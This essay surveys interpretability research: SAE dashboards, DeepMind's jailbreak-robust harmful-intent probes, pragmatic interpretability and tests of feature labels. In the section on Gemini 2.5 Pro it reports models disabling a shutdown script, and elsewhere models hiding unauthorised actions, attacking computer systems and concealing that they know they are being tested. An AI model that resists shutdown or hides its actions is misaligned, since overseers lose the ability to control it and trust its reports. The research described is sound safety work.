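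Most of what a reader learns from a dashboard is that something exists. A well-known example is a single neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, in a network trained to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos recount that later researchers removed the neuron and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it. The neuron did track sentiment, but it was less important than it had seemed. Removal is an imperfect test, though, because other neurons may carry the same information.

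By the same standard, newer methods that intervene on a model are better, because they yield predictions about what will change. Lee and colleagues agree but say many of these methods still fall short. An intervention on one feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as an intervention on a quite different feature. So steering a feature and seeing the expected result is better evidence for its label than reading its page, but it doesn't prove the label is right.

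*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites Stephen Casper's 2023 argument that weak evaluation slows progress towards practical tools. It adds that researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with one another, and should also compare them with ordinary baselines such as prompting.

All these criticisms are compatible with interpretability done well. If browsing misleads people, they can test their interpretations more and be slower to trust them. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a much broader claim, that reverse-engineering a network from its parts is probably the wrong goal. If they are right, even a carefully tested account of a feature would be of limited use.

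The essay argues partly from how people study other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The essay also points out that a modern model takes up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. That much compression has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

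They also argue from the field's record. AI Frontiers lists several methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps and SAEs. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's behavior.

The compression argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against more modest aims, because an account of why a model gave one particular answer doesn't have to summarise everything else the model can do. The alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, representation engineering, is also closer to SAEs than it may seem. It studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons, and an SAE feature is such a pattern. In practice, though, representation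 engineering usually starts from a concept the researcher has chosen, such as honesty, which leaves less room for reading a theme into whatever turns up.

### Replies to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University (2025) answers the broader charge against interpretability. Some skeptics argue that neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that people designed and built these networks, which are closed, deterministic systems. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. To those who say that interpretability has produced no improvements, he offers examples. In 2013, researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build a better one. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern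 from earlier in its text, led to better designs for another type of model.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes free-form analysis that draws on intuition and trial and error, and by that definition a great deal of progress in AI depends on interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott are judging the narrower attempt to reverse-engineer networks, so both sides could be right about the work they have in mind.

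Potts concedes the most on safety, where he says he still has no success story for interpretability. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found it by looking inside the model. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become less adequate as the stakes rise.

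None of this shows that reading dashboards leads to true beliefs, although Potts says he wants "wild exploratory experiments" to continue. A more direct defence of browsing is that a false first guess does no harm if someone tests it later. Similarly, Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that all scientific explanations are provisional, and that scientists who accept this are less likely to mistake a partial explanation for a complete one. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers write down their predictions before they see the results. Leavitt and Morcos themselves call intuition "an indispensable first step".

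The defence is sound as long as the test could show that the guess is wrong. The researcher who believes in the late-trains feature might type in a new sentence about a late train that also contains an apology, see the feature fire on the apology, and feel even more certain. The useful tests are a sentence about a late train with no apology and an apology that doesn't mention trains. Several of the Anthropic team's tests of the code-error feature worked this way.

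The defence also assumes that the test happens before anyone relies on the guess. A wrong guess may waste one researcher's afternoon. But if the researcher publishes it as a label, people searching for features about trains will find it and have no way of knowing that nobody tested the feature on an apology from a bank.

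## The case for starting from tasks, and the teams that changed course

Researchers who choose a task before opening any dashboards can find out early whether the dashboards help with it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 trying to improve SAEs without starting from a task. When it then tried SAEs on a practical problem, they did worse than a linear probe. During 2025, the team changed its research topics and how it chose projects. Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities in December 2026, for partly different reasons.

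### The harmful-intent experiment

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why the DeepMind team wanted a practical test of SAEs. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against one. The team could see that SAEs picked up far more structure than chance would produce, but also that many of the features that fired when someone typed a sentence into Neuronpedia had no crisp explanation. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as telling whether a model is faking good behaviour, they should already help with some task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability.

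They chose the task of detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. This is difficult because of jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. Attackers keep inventing new ones, so a useful detector has to recognise a harmful request even when it comes with a jailbreak that was not in the training data.

The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe can use every direction in the model's activations, so it may learn coincidental patterns in its training data. If many of the harmful examples involve role-play, for instance, the probe may partly learn to detect role-play and miss harmful requests without it. A sparse probe can use only a few SAE features. If those features represent concepts like danger and violence, the probe should ignore the coincidental patterns and still detect harmful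 requests in new jailbreaks. This reasoning assumes that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, and that the SAE has a feature for each of them.

For training, the team combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca. They added four jailbreaks, including one that asks the model to play a "cocky genius", and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The unfamiliar test used other datasets, two jailbreaks held back from training, and new disguises such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 3,850 for the unfamiliar test, and 1,014 for checking the probes on familiar kinds of prompts.

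All the probes used activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. The team scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where it misordered about one pair in a thousand.

The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Five features closed most of the gap, and about twenty were enough to fit the training data and do well on new prompts of the same kind. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, though, the sparse probes did distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The original SAEs' training data did not include the model's own chat replies, so the team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap with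 the linear probe.

The team traced part of the problem to information that the SAEs had discarded, which mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. They trained an ordinary linear probe, with no limit on how much of its input it could use, on the SAE's reconstruction x′ instead of the original activation x. With the original SAEs, this lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

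Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes for the sparse probes' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have failed. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents meaningful ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the meaningful ones.

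SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data, though the team hadn't planned to use them that way. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. The researchers checked the data and saw that only the harmless prompts contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They found this through directed search rather than open-ended browsing, and they doubt they would have noticed it using linear probes alone. They then removed flaws of this kind from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed.

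The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". Smith and colleagues say the probing result alone would not have made them change course. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering and at making models forget dangerous knowledge. The clear successes mostly came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team planned to work instead on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason in writing. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but said that SAEs were not useless and that work on their known flaws was still valuable.

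### The same test on 113 datasets

The result of one experiment on one concept could be due to chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines, happy tweets and places in Manhattan. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the results are not fully independent.

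For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. Anyone who tries many SAE probes risks mistaking a lucky result for a real one. To avoid this, the researchers used separate validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, then checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved the final test score.

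With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would have dropped slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because a method sometimes performs better on the validation data than on new data.

The researchers expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, because a probe with little or poor data has a greater need for a good starting set of concepts. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions, even though the practitioner chose them for up to 40 datasets in some settings. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

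The study also tested whether reading feature labels could improve the SAE probes. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the probe's eight features had a label about materials for scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the features by how relevant their labels seemed. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the score on unfamiliar text by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. A third task, recognising which historical figures were politicians, needed all eight. Labels therefore give some useful information about which features to trust, but the gains on these tasks were small.

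Kantamneni and colleagues also found a simpler way to catch flawed datasets. They ran an ordinary linear probe over a large body of text and read the passages that activated it most strongly, which amounts to making part of a dashboard for the probe. Reading examples was still useful in this case, but the SAE was unnecessary.

### What the failures count against

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a sparse probe on that SAE might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. If a hundred small cues make a request sound harmful, a probe limited to twenty would miss eighty of them, although the SAE would have a feature for each one. In Marks's view, the experiment tested a general claim about classifiers, that they generalise better when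 they rely on a few sensible concepts. He thought the arguments for this claim had been weak from the start.

The objection is convincing for the sparse probes but not for the test on reconstructions. The probe in that test could use everything the SAE had kept, and it still got worse on unfamiliar prompts, which would not have happened if the decomposition had left nothing out.

Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons. Several attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had also failed, and researchers kept finding flaws in them, such as missing features and features that don't fire when they should. The successes were narrow or involved discovering something new. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He would have accepted a slightly lower score than the linear probe's, but he took the size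 of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks accepted much of this but thought some of it counted against interpretability as a whole. He didn't regard a linear probe as an interpretability method if the researcher used it only as a classifier and never studied its direction. In his view, when such a probe beat an SAE, the task hadn't called for interpretability. He also thought researchers had been choosing the wrong tasks.

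He prefers tests that use a person's understanding of the features. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may learn to rely on gender. A researcher can read the features the classifier uses and switch off those about gender, without collecting any labelled examples of gender. Few other methods could do this. But it later turned out that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and Marks concedes that this makes the result less impressive.

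In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that an SAE might have captured the model's concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one behind the human labels. If so, a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. A member of the DeepMind team wrote that he had come to see SAEs as something like a clustering algorithm, which can suggest hypotheses but won't reveal the "true" directions a model uses. Marks agreed and said he had always treated them that way.

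They disagreed more about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated, which is also what people usually hope to get from browsing. He saw more value in overseeing a part of a model's thinking that researchers can name but can't isolate with data. Another participant doubted that researchers would often face this situation if they put enough effort into creating the data.

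### Pragmatic interpretability

The DeepMind team turned these lessons into a general method in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. Looking back on its SAE research, the team thought it had measured the wrong thing. It had tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity. Several new designs did this, but nobody could say how low the error had to be or what a researcher could do with an SAE that reached that level. The team wrote that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

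Under the new approach, a project starts from what the post calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) go well. One example is being able to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't study future models yet, so they pick a proxy task on a current model. The post suggests checking the task by asking whether success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that only catches models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every more careful lie.

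A proxy task can be as small as a prediction. A researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives people might predict that a certain small change to the prompt will stop it. The team advises against stating results only in interpretability terms, such as by reporting that a feature affects the model's behaviour and that its dashboard suggests it represents awareness of being tested. They consider this weaker evidence than showing that a direction made from test-related prompts changes how often the model blackmails people. Anyone can count blackmail attempts, but the claim about the feature depends on someone having read its dashboard correctly.

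The other part of the approach is method minimalism. Researchers try the quickest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated methods only when those fail. The team admits that it shares the field's bias towards "fancy" techniques. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on steering a model that suspected it was being tested, where a simple method did better than complex ones.

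The post still allows exploration out of curiosity, as long as researchers limit the time and finish with a test. One project began with a loose comparison between a reasoning model and its base model. The researchers noticed that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The base model could also reconsider fairly well if given the word "Wait". The researchers guessed that training had mostly taught the model when to reconsider, not how. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

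#### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

The team's main example of method minimalism is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. With problems still left, it received a warning that fetching another would shut down the computer. The model could also see the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, occasionally even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down".

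This looked like a model trying to preserve itself, and the researchers wanted to know whether the behaviour had a harmless explanation. They read the model's written reasoning and saw that the model was confused by instructions to both finish the maths problems and allow the shutdown. It couldn't do both, and it sometimes put the maths first. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time. They ended the investigation without looking at the model's activations.

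The result fits their explanation well, but a model with a weak tendency to keep itself running might also comply once the instruction was absolute. The finding may not apply to all models. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team speculated that these models treat disabling the script as another coding puzzle, but could not check because the models are closed.

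Someone who started by browsing Gemini's features might have found one whose label mentioned self-preservation and taken it as confirmation. Reading the model's reasoning was quicker and led to an explanation the researchers could test by editing a sentence. But this method depends on the model writing down the reasoning that drives its behaviour, which may become less common.

#### What the team still grants SAEs

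The team gave SAEs lower priority but still saw uses for them, though some people took the change of course to mean that SAEs had failed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", meaning discovery without labelled examples. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead. The March post had also recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious failures in models and for finding flaws in datasets. Both posts explain the lower priority by saying that SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

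The December post describes how researchers using SAEs to study why models make things up found features that seemed to fire on a name only when the model had learned facts about it, or only when it hadn't. Steering with these features made the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or say "I don't know" to easy ones. The post also credits SAEs with helping to extract a hidden goal from a model, and a related method with showing that a model plans ahead. It reports that SAEs made better classifiers than the alternatives for detecting personal information in one case, though the alternatives did better when all the text was in English.

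This partly supports browsing, because the team thinks SAEs work best when people don't know what they are looking for, which is how browsers start. But the team disagrees with browsers about what should happen next, because it doesn't count a finding as a discovery until the finding has passed a test that doesn't depend on the dashboard.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components work together. Over the previous year, its priorities had shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing the causes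 of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science on how models think and generalise from their training.

DeepMind changed course partly because it was disappointed with its older methods. Lindsey instead stresses how much safety work now needs interpretability. One reason is that people may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers will learn less from the method that explained Gemini's behaviour and will more often have to look at activations.

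The other reasons arose because Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this and what in its situation led it to act. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

Lindsey had told the DeepMind team a year earlier that objective tasks didn't help him much while he was doing research. The new priorities don't contradict this, because Anthropic's update commits the team only to starting from a problem, which it can do without using a metric to guide the work. An investigation of a cybersecurity incident, for example, starts from a definite question, but nobody has to score its progress along the way.

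With this change, the goal that SAEs were meant to serve became less important, but Anthropic had not abandoned SAEs. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on predicting which features will steer a model's behaviour. In June, Anthropic published a new variant of the SAE and described SAEs in general as "a valuable tool".

### Teams that kept the older aim

Goodfire, an interpretability company, still aims to explain whole networks, an ambition DeepMind gave up, but its researchers study a network's own neurons instead of SAE features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for this aim is much better than he had feared. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence that people can describe and predict what individual neurons do. A team can therefore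 lose confidence in SAEs without concluding that it should start from tasks.

Other researchers are now testing neurons the way DeepMind tested SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. This matches DeepMind's March 2025 result. When people can name a concept and collect examples of it, a classifier trained on those examples is hard to beat.

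The older aim of reverse-engineering networks probably still had more people working on it at the end of 2025. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a page in an annual survey of AI safety research, lists 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability*, which covers other approaches, including pragmatic ones, lists 30 to 60. These are rough estimates, and at least one researcher, Lee Sharkey, appears on both pages.

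### Objections to starting from tasks

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the DeepMind post's reasoning in a comment. The post asks researchers to explain how their work will help AI go well, to consider where they have an advantage, and to prefer work that pays off within about ten years. Ngo expects this kind of thinking to steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world.

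One commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo said he did not oppose small steps. He wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he feared that pragmatic interpretability would turn into engineering, or into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

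In their post, the DeepMind researchers anticipate part of Ngo's objection and concede that he might be right. They disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, and they want some people to keep doing it. They argue only that most interpretability researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so one more person would do more good on a pragmatic project. The survey's estimates give this some support, although trying to reverse-engineer a network is not the same as following one's curiosity.

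Ngo's examples also don't show how often curiosity leads to discoveries. People remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and know much less about people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. How far researchers should follow their curiosity also depends heavily on how much time there is. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years has good reason to want results sooner than Darwin produced them, whereas someone who expects it in fifty has time for more research that leads nowhere.

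Another objection is that measuring everything by tasks can push understanding aside. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, published in May 2026, the blogger yogesh wrote that interpretability work can be judged by whether researchers learned something real about a model or by whether a method improved some chosen metric. A method can do well on either measure and badly on the other. The blogger predicts that the metric will gradually take over because it is easier to see. Interpretability researchers also have to put time and computing power into studying a model's internals, while their competitors may only have to write a prompt. The blogger therefore expects the surviving projects to be those that beat the prompt, whether or not they explained anything.

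The DeepMind post partly answers this by separating projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute understanding. It requires comparisons with simpler methods mainly for the first kind. A project about understanding has to make a prediction that could fail, but it doesn't have to outperform simpler methods. It is uncertain whether teams will keep to this distinction. A manager choosing between two projects may well prefer the one with the better numerical result, and neither the post nor the essay has data on which projects teams have dropped.

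The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced that month in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. As yogesh points out, the researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description, and that the description may include things the activation doesn't contain. The essay concludes that the method fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety tool.

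The evidence on safety is better than the essay suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they did better than agents using the baseline methods. The tool also helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release by revealing cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The essay is more convincing about understanding. A fluent description of an activation is as easy to believe as a neat label on a dashboard, and the researchers checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods before relying on them.

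## Whether an impression from a dashboard predicts what the feature does

After reading a feature's strongest examples, a researcher usually has a short description of it, such as "apologies" or "errors in code". That description implies that the feature should fire when the concept appears in new text and stay at zero when it doesn't. If the model uses the feature, changing it should also change what the model writes. Defenders and critics of browsing disagree about how often these predictions come true, and several groups have tested them since 2020.

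### How twenty good examples can mislead

A reader can understand every passage correctly and still form a very wrong impression of a feature. Suppose a feature labeled "legal contracts" fires on 10,000 tokens in a large body of text, strongly on 1,000 and weakly on 9,000. The label fits 95% of the strong firings and 30% of the weak ones. The text mentions contracts on 12,000 tokens.

The label then fits 950 strong firings and 2,700 weak ones, or 3,650 altogether. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that the label fits, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires:

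precision = 3,650 / 10,000 = 36.5%

recall = 3,650 / 12,000 ≈ 30.4%

The label is wrong for almost two thirds of the feature's firings, and the feature misses about 70% of the mentions of contracts. It still looks nearly perfect to someone reading the dashboard, because the top 20 examples all come from the strong firings and about 19 of them will be about contracts.

The label could be defended on the grounds that strong firings matter more, as Bricken and colleagues argued. If each strong firing is ten times as strong as a weak one, the label accounts for 64% of the feature's total activation, compared with 36.5% of firings. Ignoring the weak firings would raise precision to 95% but lower recall to 950 / 12,000, or about 8%. That may be enough for a rough idea of what the model represents, but a contract detector built this way would miss more than nine mentions in ten.

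### The BERT neuron that changed its meaning

The best-known case of misleading top examples comes from the language model BERT. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) collected the sentences that most activated single neurons in the model's last layer. The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset, although the model was the same. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

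To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the top examples did have something in common. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions in the model's activations. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

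A pattern was nearly six times as common among a neuron's top sentences as among random sentences, so finding one is good evidence that the top sentences belong together. But the top sentences for random directions showed patterns just as often, so finding one is no evidence that the neuron is a more meaningful unit than a random direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the kind of sentence farthest out in a given direction differs between collections. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 in 40.

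The researchers did find some directions with a stable meaning. They checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs passed this check, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections, though that is still far more than would pass all four by chance.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the illusion by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently than most. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. That is a low standard, and the paper notes that a neuron could still reach its maximum only in certain contexts. The BERT result may also apply less to SAE dashboards, because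 it concerns native neurons with one activation per sentence, whereas the dashboards show SAE features with an activation for each token. But a dashboard usually draws on one body of text, so its reader cannot tell whether the theme would hold in other text.

### People predicting a network from pictures

Researchers have tested whether top examples help people predict what activates a unit in an image-recognition network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for one unit of the InceptionV1 network, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images generated to activate the unit as much as possible, compared with 50% for guessing.

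This is the best evidence that impressions from top examples can be accurate, but it gives less support to the claim that browsing trains judgment. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about such networks did not do significantly better than those who didn't. The experts may not have spent hours browsing this network, and scores this high left them little room to do better. Still, spotting the obvious theme in a set of top examples doesn't seem to take much experience, so if browsing trains a skill, it is probably a different one.

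The researchers had made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs from the two extremes of the unit's activation. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also tested photographs with less extreme activations. They recruited more than 1,900 people online and tested 767 units from nine networks. On the easy version, people were right about 80% of the time, and newer or larger networks were no easier to predict.

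For two of the networks, the researchers then kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply at this first step, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The units people had predicted best at the extremes did not reliably stay predictable. Some decline was inevitable because the two photographs now differed less in activation. But a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so someone who understood the unit, and not just its most extreme examples, should usually have recognised such a photograph.

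Zimmermann and colleagues published the responses so that others could develop automatic measures of interpretability. One of the two simple predictors they tried, whether a unit responds to only a few images, had no meaningful relation to how well people did. This is a small warning for SAE training, which relies on the hope that sparse features will be meaningful, although the result concerns the native units of image networks.

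### Testing automated labels

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, then measuring how closely the predictions correlated with the real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied stricter tests to the labels of 300 neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8, putting them in the top 0.6%.

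A language model wrote sentences containing words that fitted each label, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on those words. They also searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them. The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels (recall, in the terms of the invented example), and the labels covered 50% of the text on which the neurons fired (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, fired on "Wednesday" but not in a sentence about shopping on Thursday. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

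The labels still contained information, since randomly matched labels and neurons scored zero. But the original score did not predict which of these labels would do better on the stricter measure (the correlation was −0.1).

A small calculation shows how a bad label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong. Of the ten passages used for scoring, five are top examples, which all contain "2000", and five are random. The mistake can show up only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If a fraction p of all passages contain it, the chance of that is

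1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the mistake. Someone who reads only a dashboard's top examples has the same problem.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's answers. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activations of a group of neurons with related labels with the values they had when the prompt said 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. They repeated the test with several kinds of task. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons with labels about numbers did somewhat better.

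Neurons that the researchers chose by measuring how closely their activity followed the concept had much more effect than either group. The model therefore did use some neurons for these concepts, but the labels were a poor way to find them. The researchers never found a task where changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. This may be due more to the neurons than to the labels, since even a correct label for one neuron will fail this test if the model spreads the concept over hundreds of them.

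Newer tests of labels include weaker activations. In "detection", a language model is given a label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it is given the label and passages with certain tokens marked, and predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. These tests are better than scoring five top examples, but the results are easy to misread when half the test passages activate the feature, because a feature usually activates on a much smaller share of real text.

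Suppose a label leads to the right answer for 90% of the passages in each half, and the feature fires in 1% of ordinary passages. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the label would correctly pick out 90 of the 100 that activate the feature and wrongly pick out 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 1,080 predictions that the feature fires, or about 8%, would be right. The real figure depends on which kind of mistake is more common, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the feature fires nine times out of ten when its concept appears.

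### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

A label can predict a feature's activations well without revealing anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models.

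A random network can produce readable features because it still gives a word the same starting representation each time it appears. In an untrained version of the largest model, one feature fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and sports shoes. The researchers also made a control in which each word received new random numbers every time it appeared. Labels for that version scored about as well as guessing, so a good score requires some regularity in the activations, though that regularity doesn't have to come from training.

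Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs look for. If an activation x is a sum of a few directions, then x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE could recover structure that was already in the text. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and in small simulations random networks seemed to make their inputs look even sparser. The researchers do not determine which effect matters more.

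They did find a difference between trained and random models that the average scores had hidden. In trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens. In random models, most features fired on only one word or a few, and those that fired on many different words usually had poor labels, while some such features in the trained model had accurate ones. So if the twenty passages on a dashboard share only the word "trainers", the feature could come from an untrained network, but this is less likely if they express one idea in different words.

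The comparison may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues discuss earlier work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the way that many language concepts are.

#### Known features that SAEs missed

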